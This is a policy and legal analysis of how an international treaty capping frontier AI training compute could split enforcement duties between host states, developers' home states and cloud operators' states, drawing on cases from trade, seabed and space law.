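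Google DeepMind's run across four American regions was much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that it needed connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which data centers can largely get from existing internet links. In tests of the method, models averaged 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent with conventional training.

Power and cooling limits give developers a strong reason to spread training across more distant sites. Shilov (2026) reported in November, in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, that the largest clusters are outgrowing single sites and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect regions. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build bigger single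 sites first. In Europe or the Gulf, sites that far apart would usually be in different countries.

Training over the ordinary internet is further behind. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with participants who could join and leave freely. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 4.8 x 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the limit in the draft treaty. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023.

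Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier models. The computation used in these decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI thinks frontier-size runs over the internet are technically feasible, but that decentralized networks are unlikely to gather enough chips for them this decade.

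That is reassuring only if the draft treaty's limit is near the frontier. At 20-fold growth a year, training runs over the internet would take only about three months to grow from Covenant-72B's compute to the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a run above the limit was probably possible by mid-2026.

The only meaningful location for such a run might be where its chips are, since participants could be anywhere and might not know each other. A treaty could still cover the participants. Lidin and colleagues expected each one to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together are about as powerful as 18 H100s. Scher and colleagues would require states to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so even the smallest participant's chips would be registered.

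### Who could add up the parts

The developer knows the full size of its run, so the simplest rule would require it to report that size to every country involved. Inspectors could then check the report at the developer's offices. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. In the London case, Britain could do much of this even though the chips are in Virginia.

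A data center operator knows much less, because it can see that a customer is using 400 chips but not what that customer is doing at another company's site. Kryś and colleagues say operators might notice how much data the chips exchange with other sites and where it goes, but that this is difficult unless cloud companies share information. A developer could also disguise the pattern. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, the sites combined their results only once every 38 minutes.

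The host states have the same problem, because each sees only its own third of the run. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues solves this with a central body. Before starting any run above 10^22 FLOP, parties must notify the body and give it the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Each third of the split run is 40 times that threshold, so all three countries would have to report, and the body could then notice that the reports described the same model.

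The draft also treats chips in different places as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits a second or if they are networked to work together. Without the second condition, it might have missed Google DeepMind's four regions, whose connections were much slower than that.

A developer that wanted to break the treaty would not report honestly, so inspectors would need another way to find unreported computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one called "compute accounting". Each data center keeps a record of what its chips did, inspectors check the record, and the data center shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

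At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. If the run were split across the three sites, each would have fewer than 12,000 unexplained chip-days and would pass inspection on its own. Inspectors would find the violation only if they added up the unexplained chip-days from all three sites.

They would also need very accurate records from large data centers. Google's Bristow site has an estimated 210,000 H100-equivalents and could in principle do the entire 1.2 x 10^24 run in about four hours, so a few unexplained hours there would matter more than an unexplained month at one of the small sites.

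Some training systems already combine the work of their sites in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google method in which a central program does this, and each site regularly reports to it how many steps it has taken and how much data it has processed. Anyone with those numbers and the size of the model could estimate the total computation. Inspectors could ask for the numbers, though a developer might falsify them or use a system with no central program.

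None of this would work fully if one of the three countries were outside the treaty. The central body would receive reports of only 8 x 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit. To close this gap, the two member states would have to require the developer to disclose all its training, including training in countries outside the treaty.

### Attaching duties to the market instead

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly does not depend on where training takes place. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free.

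If the London company sold access to its model in France, the EU AI Act would require it to document the model, publish a summary of its training data, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and appoint a representative in the EU. The Act's preamble states that the copyright duty applies wherever the model was trained.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold applies to the total computation used for training, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing the run among three countries.

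The weakness of this approach for a renouncing state is that a company can train a model and never release it. The Act does not generally cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under its preamble, the duties also do not apply to a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. Storing the London company's model in Ireland would not place it on the EU market, so the company could probably keep it there for its own research without taking on these duties.

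The Act can apply somewhat earlier to a model intended for the market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be before the run has finished. But the Act sets no limit on the size of a training run.

A renouncing state could go further and ban the sale of any model trained above its limit. The ban would give the state some influence over foreign developers that have no staff or chips on its territory but want its customers. Those developers could leave that market and sell elsewhere. A company that built a model mainly to speed up its own AI research might not need customers for it, so the ban would give it little reason to stop.

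## Who can stop a training run, the host state or the home state?

A treaty can make two states responsible for the same training run, but they have different ways to stop it. The host state can send people into the data center. The home state has to work through the company, but can still do so if the company moves to another country.

Suppose a British developer rents a cluster near Abu Dhabi from Oracle, an American operator, and the developer's training run is about to pass the agreed limit. The table shows what each government could do if its own law allowed it.

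| Government | What it can do | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (host) | Enter the site, cut the power, withdraw permits, seize chips and stored data | The building, its power use and the operator's local records | The developer may have a copy of the model abroad |
| Britain (developer's home) | Prosecute the company and its managers, freeze its money, ban payments and technical help | Contracts, bills, code and staff in Britain | It cannot enter the site without the UAE's consent |
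| United States (operator's home) | Order the operator to close the customer's account, withhold chips and support | The operator's records | The operator may not know what the customer is computing |

### The host's control of the site

The host state can stop a training run most directly, because its officials can switch off the machines from inside the building. Cutting off the grid may not stop a run at once, since large data centers have backup generators and some produce their own electricity.

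Switching off the chips does not destroy the model, because a company with a recent copy abroad could resume training on another cluster. The host state should therefore secure the stored copies as well as the chips, although it cannot recover a copy that has already left the country.

China's 2021 campaign against bitcoin mining shows how well a host state can shut down large computing sites. Chinese authorities cut off electricity to miners, who run computers around the clock to earn new coins, and ordered them to close. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of world mining fell from almost half in April to zero in July, as many miners moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. By September China's share was back above a fifth, apparently because some miners had resumed in secret.

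A frontier training run would be harder to hide than bitcoin mining, because training chips need fast connections to each other, while mining machines can work separately in small sheds. But a developer could still move abroad, as the miners did.

### Pressure from the home state

The home state may be able to stop a run fastest by ordering people within its own territory to halt it. If the engineers who control the Abu Dhabi run work in London, British police can order them to halt it from their desks. If the engineers are abroad and refuse, Britain has to rely on slower forms of pressure.

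Britain could prosecute the company and its directors, or forbid British banks to pay Oracle. An operator that stops receiving money will eventually close the account, but a developer may have paid months in advance. Withholding new chips is slower still, because the chips already installed will keep working for years.

Withdrawing software and support can work much faster. In July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a large Russian shareholder, Microsoft cut off its services to the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The parallel is only partial because Microsoft was not responding to an order from its own government. Still, the case shows that a supplier can disrupt a business in another country without sending anyone there, and that the business may turn to its local courts.

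On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to use a different home-state power, taxation. He said that American companies could build data centers abroad, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said the administration would not allow a proposed data center in Finland to go ahead. The stated aim was to keep data centers and their jobs in the United States and stay ahead of China.

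Trump did not explain how the tax would work or when it would start, and he had not yet told the officials who would have to design it. According to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections. Congress holds the power to tax, so Trump would probably need Democratic votes. Investors may react to the threat anyway. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes it as a policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the Gulf.

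The threat is evidence that a home government thinks it can influence where its companies build without asking any host state. But a tax on American companies that "build" abroad might not apply to the Abu Dhabi campus, because G42, which is not American, is building it. A renouncing state would need more than a tax, since a rich developer could pay it and keep training.

### What each government can see

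The host state needs the operator's records to learn which customer is using the chips, how many and for how long. The home state can start with the developer's bills. If each H100 costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, which could easily go unnoticed among a large company's other computing costs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million and would be much easier to notice.

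The operator's home state may also be able to get the records. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities make a provider under American jurisdiction hand over data it holds or controls, wherever the data are. They need the right legal order to do so. Congress passed the act after a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland.

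Foreign governments dislike this. In a cable on November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed American diplomats to respond to their concerns by December 19. The cable mentioned a debate about the law in Malaysia. The host state's data protection rules may also conflict with an American order.

The CLOUD Act covers providers' records about their customers as well as the customers' own data, so it could probably reach usage logs. But American investigators would normally need to suspect a crime, and training a large model is not one in the United States. British investigators might have more success. An agreement with the United States, in force since 2022, lets them order data directly from American providers in cases of serious crime that carries a possible sentence of at least three years. If Britain made forbidden training a crime with such a sentence, its investigators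 might be able to get Oracle's logs without asking either the American government or the UAE.

### The operator's home state

Richardson and colleagues suggest that data center operators could keep records, check developers' commitments about their use of computing power, and enforce regulations. They also warn that a government with a legal claim to jurisdiction may not have control. Control depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

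An operator that sells cloud services can close a customer's account from another country, which the developer's home state cannot do. In the Abu Dhabi example, an American order to Oracle could end the run even if the developer and the UAE both wanted it to continue. The operator has less power at a site where it only rents out space, because the customer controls its own machines. A local subsidiary that ran the site might also refuse the order if Emirati law forbade compliance.

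The operator's home state is therefore a third source of control, but nothing requires it to use this power for a treaty it has not joined. If the United States had accepted no limits itself, it would have little reason to make Oracle give up a paying customer.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The Netherlands recently tested how far a host state can control a foreign-owned company. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes basic chips, many of them for cars. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked its Goods Availability Act over poor governance and risks to Europe's chip supply.

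In October the Enterprise Chamber, a company law court in Amsterdam, suspended Zhang Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, as a director of Nexperia. It also placed nearly all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent administration, so Wingtech still owned the company but no longer controlled it.

Dutch authority did not extend to Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which packaged most of the chips. Beijing blocked exports from the plant, and carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's measures remained in force.

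Meanwhile, the company split in practice. The Dutch side stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese side. Wafers are the silicon discs that chips are made from. Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, reports that the Chinese business reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months later. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from the business's top executive and was reported by China Daily, a state newspaper.

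Wingtech sued the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia and other defendants in Dongguan in May 2026, seeking 8 billion yuan in damages and the return of its control over Nexperia. *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Wingtech accuses them of unlawfully carrying out or assisting "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch side.

The Chinese court froze assets worth 2.1 billion yuan. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). Nexperia then brought its own $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech and others had built a separate supply chain in China (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

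In November 2026 the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from the Chinese court and not to enforce a Chinese order preserving assets. Wingtech could face penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that the company says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Neither side has won after more than a year, and each country's courts have power over the people and property within their reach.

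A renouncing host would have an easier task than the Dutch government did. The Netherlands wanted Nexperia to keep producing, which required cooperation from the plant in China. A host that only wants to stop a training run needs control of the chips on its own soil. The developer's home state could still retaliate, for example by refusing to sell the host chips for hospitals and universities.

### Data embassies

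Some hosts are offering to give up part of their authority over data centers. A "data embassy" is a data center, or a separate part of one, where the host lets a foreign state's law protect or govern the data. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* notes that the first came from a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government records in it, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent.

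Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law. The country's communications regulator, CST (2025), asked for public comments between April 14 and May 14, 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes the kinds of hub that the draft would allow:

| Hub | Who uses it | Which law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, exclusively | An agreement between the two states sets immunities for staff, premises, data and technology |
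| Extended | Foreign operators | The law of the relevant foreign country, under an agreement between the two states, with that country's government guaranteeing compliance |
| Virtual | Service providers and their customers | The law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, for the customer's content |

CMS's undated page *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says the draft has not become law, and no later enactment appears to have followed. The idea has still spread commercially. *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in October that Oracle was offering "digital embassies" as it expanded in the Gulf.

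If Saudi Arabia passed the law and then renounced frontier AI, a private hub would cause the most trouble. The data center would remain on Saudi territory, as an ordinary embassy remains on its host's, so a promise to prevent training "in its territory" would still cover it. But if the hub agreement barred Saudi inspectors from the premises, they could not check what the chips were doing. The agreement would not excuse a breach, because a state cannot reduce its obligations to its treaty partners by making a deal with someone else. Under a due diligence standard, giving up the right to inspect could itself breach the promise.

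A virtual hub would leave the host more authority. The foreign courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over customer content, which probably includes training code and model weights, but not over the building or its power supply. The draft also lets Saudi authorities act if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against the Kingdom or another state. It is doubtful that this covers a training run that has not yet hurt anyone.

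The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect the country's safety, national security or sovereignty, but the draft law's provisions would continue for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data and services. In that time, the 35,000 advanced chips that the United States has approved for the Saudi company Humain could complete about four runs of 10^26 FLOP. The draft provides that nothing in it prejudices national security, so the government might be able to act sooner, but a treaty partner would not want to depend on that reading.

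A host state that has renounced training runs above a limit could keep its promise and still offer data embassies if every agreement banned those runs and let inspectors check the chips. The host could leave the foreign state's protection of its data in place, since inspectors can learn a lot from power use and chip records without reading files. The host would also need the right to shut off the machines immediately, and the 120-day period would apply only to removing data.

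### When one state says stop and the other says continue

If one state forbids a run and the other merely allows it, the company can obey both by stopping. The US Supreme Court used this reasoning in 1993 against London reinsurers accused of conspiring to restrict insurance in the United States. British law allowed what they had done but did not require it, so the Court found no conflict with American law.

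A real conflict could arise if the host state had ordered a model for its own armed forces, or if the home state used emergency powers to make a developer fulfill a government contract.

The state that wants the run to stop would usually have the advantage. Training needs a working site as well as engineers, code and money, so either government can block a run by withholding what it controls. The main exception is when the host state takes over the cluster and the partly trained model and finishes the run with its own people. The home state could then do little to stop the run by acting against the company, because the host would be doing the training.

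Courts sometimes excuse a company that broke one state's law because another state made it do so. In 2013, an American jury awarded buyers about $147 million in a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C makers. An appeals court in New York dismissed the case in 2021 because it found that Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices. A company cannot rely on such leniency, and a state could write its training ban to rule out this excuse.

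Whether a court will enforce a contract that local law forbids a company to carry out often depends on where the company had to perform it. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), the English Court of Appeal refused to make a charterer pay the full agreed freight in Spain, because Spanish law had capped the rate. By the same reasoning, if the UAE banned large training runs, an English court would probably not enforce a contract to carry one out in Abu Dhabi.

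An order from the operator's home state may not be enough to stop a training run. In 1986 the United States froze Libyan assets, including dollar deposits at the London branch of Bankers Trust, an American bank. In 1987 an English court ordered the bank to pay its Libyan customer anyway, because English law governed the account and the bank could lawfully pay in London. An operator could face the same problem if its home state ordered it to cut off a customer and the host state's law governed the contract. The contract should allow the operator to suspend service to obey its own government.

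### Could an expelled developer claim compensation?

Under an investment treaty, a state promises to treat investors from the other country fairly and to compensate them if it expropriates their property. The investor can usually take the state to arbitration. These treaties normally protect shareholders too, so a parent company can claim for losses in its local subsidiary, whereas Belgium could not claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in the Barcelona Traction case.

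Many of the developers discussed here could not use an investment treaty directly. The United States has no investment treaty with Britain, so Google could not bring a treaty claim as an American company if Britain stopped DeepMind's training. Britain and the UAE signed one in 1992, so a British developer in Abu Dhabi would be better placed to bring a claim if the UAE renounced frontier AI and expelled it. The developer would still have to show that it had an investment there, and a short rental of someone else's chips might not qualify.

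A company could also hold its investment through a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty, but it would need to plan ahead. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before challenging Australia's plain packaging law for cigarettes. In 2015 the tribunal rejected the case as an abuse of rights, because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company reorganized.

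A general ban on large training runs would be fairly easy to defend on the merits. Philip Morris lost a separate case against Uruguay in 2016, when the tribunal accepted Uruguay's cigarette rules as genuine public health measures. A developer that could still use the cluster to answer customers' queries would also find it hard to show that a training ban had destroyed its investment. Expelling the company, or stopping only foreign developers, would be much riskier.

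A state's earlier promises to the investor could affect whether it owes compensation. In *Methanex* (2005), a Canadian company lost its claim over California's ban on a gasoline additive. The tribunal said that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose does not normally require compensation, but made an exception where the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. A Gulf state that attracted a developer with a twenty-year guarantee of stable rules could fall under that exception.

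Germany's exit from nuclear power suggests what it might cost a state to renounce a technology. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany reversed a recent decision to let its reactors run longer and closed several immediately. The Swedish state company Vattenfall, which owned large stakes in two of them, began arbitration against Germany. In 2021 Germany settled by paying four power companies about €2.4 billion, including about €1.4 billion to Vattenfall. No tribunal ruled on Vattenfall's claim, and Germany's constitutional court had already required some compensation.

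Investment tribunals usually award money, and Germany did not have to restart the reactors. A renouncing host could therefore close a foreign developer's cluster and keep its promise under the AI treaty, but it might have to compensate the developer. The host can reduce that risk before it signs by telling developers about the limit and not promising them that the rules will never change.

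## How could an AI agreement assign responsibility between the two states?

A treaty could specify in a few sentences whether the host state, the home state or both must stop a training run, but no treaty in force does. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and deals with AI systems in general. Eight of the twenty governments surveyed negotiated or signed it, but none of them thereby took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

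That leaves proposals by researchers, and older treaties on other subjects that already make more than one state responsible for a private company.

### "Borders and jurisdictions"

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal. Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV forbids a party from letting "any entity within its jurisdiction" carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Article II defines twenty terms, including "AI chips" and "training run", but does not define "jurisdiction".

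Other versions of the text use the same words. On If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for such a ban, the article on research also covers "any entity within its jurisdiction". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reprints Article I with the phrase "borders and jurisdictions".

Suppose Britain joins the agreement, and a British developer with offices in London trains a model on chips in a Gulf state that has not joined. The developer could run the training itself or through a Gulf subsidiary with its own staff. Britain's duty depends on what brings a training run within British jurisdiction.

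| What brings the run within British jurisdiction | The London company trains the model | Its Gulf subsidiary trains the model |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are in Britain | Britain has no duty | Britain has no duty |
| The company is British or has offices in Britain | Britain must stop it | Britain has no duty |
| A British parent controls the company | Britain must stop it | Britain must stop it |

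The draft somewhat supports a territorial reading. Article V requires each party to put all large clusters "within their jurisdiction" into declared facilities, which makes most sense for clusters on its own soil. Article VI restricts chip sales to "entities outside a Party State", so it classifies companies by location.

On the other hand, Article I mentions both borders and jurisdictions. Courts try to give every word of a treaty some effect, so "jurisdictions" should add something to "borders". But it might add only places such as ships and military bases.

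Article IV probably does cover the London company, because "within its jurisdiction" describes the entity rather than the place where it trains. It probably does not cover the Gulf subsidiary, which has its own nationality under the rule from the Barcelona Traction case. If that is right, the developer could remove Britain's duty by registering a company in the Gulf.

Another paragraph of Article IV has the opposite problem. It requires a party that "discovers" a run above the limit to report and halt it, without specifying where the run must be. Read literally, it would require Britain to halt any such run its intelligence services found anywhere in the world. Britain has no power to halt a run in another state's territory, so the duty should be to use the powers it has at home.

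In their notes to Article VIII, on research, Scher and colleagues describe a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. They intend each of the three states to be responsible for the part that happens in its jurisdiction. The article therefore bans helping with prohibited research and lists forms of help, including funding, hosting, supervising and supplying chips.

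The text does not fully achieve the purpose given in the notes. The ban on helping applies to the parties themselves, and their duty to control private entities covers research but not funding or hosting it. The article is also limited to research, such as work on new training methods. A company that used familiar methods for a forbidden training run would come under Article IV, which has no list of banned forms of help. The simplest fix would be to add that list to Article IV and apply it to private companies.

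Until the text was amended, the Executive Council would have to settle disputes about it. A party accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the complaining party could turn to the council. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, the home countries of most frontier developers. Because it would decide by consensus, either government could block a ruling that required it to control its companies abroad.

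### Companies in states that have not joined

The draft covers states outside the agreement in much more detail than companies that go to those states. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. A customer from a non-party could still rent chips in a party's territory, where inspectors would monitor the chips, though Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban this too.

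A company from a party state is harder to stop under these clauses if it rents chips in a non-party state, because renting involves no sale or transfer of chips and the cluster may predate the agreement. Article X encourages but does not require parties to help detect dangerous work in non-party states.

Article XII applies more directly. It allows a party to take "Protective Actions" if a state "or other actor" is about to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, normally taken after sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft would clearly allow a party to bomb the Gulf data center that a British subsidiary was using, even though it does not clearly require Britain to prosecute the parent company in London.

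The legal basis for such a strike would also be weak. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that hasn't joined it, and the UN Charter permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments deny that this covers a danger that is still developing. A clear duty on home states would give the parties a lawful step to take before a strike.

A gentler way to deal with a host outside the agreement is to have it accept inspections without becoming a party. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan's chip factories. A Gulf state could open its data centers to inspectors in the same way.

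### Certifying states and withholding chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses "jurisdiction" in a different sense. It proposes an international organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The organization would check whether each state's rules and regulators met a common standard. Each state's regulators would deal with local companies themselves.

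Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also ban chip exports to those states. A state might have to adopt these bans to earn a certificate. Trager and colleagues think this would reverse a common enforcement problem, because states would have to act together to avoid punishing a violator rather than to punish one.

The effect on companies abroad would depend on how the organization decided where a model comes from. If it went by the location of the chips, a British developer training in an uncertified Gulf state would produce an uncertified model and lose its customers at home. If it went by the developer's nationality, it would have to check whether British regulators supervised the company's work in the Gulf. The proposal excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so it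 would not cover a host state that let a foreign army train a model there.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) asks how a government can ensure the safety of models trained in its territory or by companies headquartered there, which covers both territorial and nationality jurisdiction. His Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of large numbers of advanced chips to any state that inspectors had not found compliant. One purpose is to prevent a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money.

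Refusing to sell chips would work well as a penalty against host states, since they need a steady supply of new ones. It would need the support of only a few suppliers, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would work less well against home states. If Britain failed to control a British developer using a cluster in Abu Dhabi, refusing to sell chips to Britain would not affect that cluster. Belfield also expects that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the restrictions.

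More recent work has not settled the question. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how such an agreement should end and assumes that NATO's members and China have signed it. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore would then be outside it, at least at first. A duty that fell only on host states would not cover the foreign clusters that developers from signatory states are most likely to use.

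Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on November 30, 2026, for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these aims would require a state to give up frontier training, and none settles whether the host or home state is responsible. Independent checks would soon raise that question, though, because governments would have to agree on who checks a model that people in London train on chips in Virginia.

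### Two sponsors for one seabed miner

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention already deals with companies that have ties to two states. No state owns the deep seabed beyond national limits, so a private company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. It also needs sponsorship from the state whose nationality it has. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it as well.

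The American Society of International Law describes how very small states became sponsors. In 2008 Nauru, with fewer than 10,000 people and an economy of $34 million a year, put forward a commercial mining company's plan. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, did the same. Both governments later asked for a delay, and in 2010 Nauru asked the Authority to find out how much a sponsor might have to pay if its company caused damage.

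*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), sets out the responsibilities of states that sponsor companies. A state never has to sponsor a company, even one of its own. If it does, it must exercise due diligence, but it does not have to guarantee that the company will comply. When two states sponsor the same company, their liability is generally "joint and several", so a claimant can demand the full amount from either.

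The ITLOS chamber also refused to give developing countries generally lighter duties. If it had, companies from rich countries could have set up in poorer ones to get weaker supervision, and the chamber warned against sponsors "of convenience".

Under a similar rule for AI, Google DeepMind's English company would need approval from both Britain and the United States. If either state refused or had not joined the agreement, the company could not start the training run. The rule would suit runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the draft by Scher and colleagues allows under supervision. No state could approve a run above 10^24 FLOP.

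Under the convention, a sponsoring state is liable only if its own failure caused actual damage, and the claimant must prove the link. ITLOS notes that this is an exception, since a state can normally be responsible for a breach that harms nobody. An AI agreement should keep the normal rule, because a forbidden training run may do no visible harm for years.

The two states would also need to define control. The companies that Nauru and Tonga sponsored later became subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a mining group based in Canada, but Canada has not sponsored either company. The International Seabed Authority has accepted the small states' sponsorship as sufficient. If an AI agreement left "control" equally open to interpretation, a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary might need approval only from Singapore.

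A company can try to get around a treaty by applying to a state that has not joined it. In April 2025 the same mining group's American subsidiary applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the convention.

### The "appropriate" state in space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires "the appropriate State Party" to supervise private companies in space. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", which could mean the state where a company is incorporated, the state it launches from, or both.

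Under a later treaty on damage from space objects, as Dahlitz points out, the host state can be strictly liable for a launch from its territory even if a foreign company carried it out. A state that launches the object or pays for the launch is also liable, and a victim can claim the full amount from any of these states. Space law also requires supervision of private companies.

When Rocket Lab launches from New Zealand, it needs a license from the United States because it is an American company and another from New Zealand because the launch site is there. New Zealand's space law lets the minister rely on a foreign license for some of its requirements, so the company does not have to prove twice that it meets them. An AI agreement could do the same for a developer that needs approval from two governments.

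Space launches are a closer comparison for AI than activity in orbit, where there is no host state. A launch site, like a data center, is in a state's territory, and governments still managed to share responsibility for launches.

### Four rules tested on four cases

An AI agreement could choose among four rules:

- **Host only:** each party stops runs on chips in its territory.
- **Home only:** each party stops its own companies, wherever they train.
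- **Both states:** each party has both duties at all times.
- **Host first:** the host acts, and the home state must step in if the host has not joined or fails to act.

The table applies them to a run in the UAE, with a British developer except where it names an American one.

| Who has renounced | Host only | Home only | Both states | Host first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the host: the UAE, with an American developer | The UAE must stop it | Nobody must | The UAE must | The UAE must |
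| Only the home state: Britain | Nobody must | Britain must | Britain must | Britain must, at once |
| Both Britain and the UAE | The UAE must | Britain must | Both must | The UAE must, then Britain if the UAE fails |
| Neither: an American developer | Nobody must | Nobody must | Nobody must | Nobody must |

A host-only rule is the easiest to verify, because chips stay in one place and inspectors don't have to work out who owns a company. But it would miss a British developer that rented chips in the UAE if the UAE hadn't joined the agreement. If nearly every state with a large cluster joined, the rule would cover almost every run, and the home state's duty would mainly guard against a host that cheated.

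A rule that holds only the developer's home state responsible fails when only the host state has agreed to give up frontier AI. The UAE could make that promise, let OpenAI train above the limit near Abu Dhabi, and remain in compliance. Since most leading developers are American or Chinese, an agreement with this rule would achieve little unless both countries joined.

The other two rules give the same result except when both states have renounced. If both states have a full duty, the failure of one does not excuse the other. Making each fully answerable, as two seabed sponsors are, would reduce the danger that each assumes the other is dealing with the problem.

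A host-first rule makes clear which state should begin, and the developer faces one set of inspectors. But someone has to decide when the host has failed. Similarly, the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally leaves a case to a national court that is willing and able to try it. The ICC took two years, from May 2012 to May 2014, to reject Libya's claim to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi itself.

An AI agreement could not allow nearly that much time. At the speeds assumed earlier, the 35,000 advanced chips that the United States has approved for one Gulf buyer could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours. Even the five days that Scher and colleagues allow for an explanation would be far too long.

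The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. Both states would ban the run and require developers to get approval before starting one, so neither could wait for the other to make a law. The host state would lead the inspections and shut off the chips. The home state would act against the company immediately if the host had not joined the agreement, and after a short deadline if it had.

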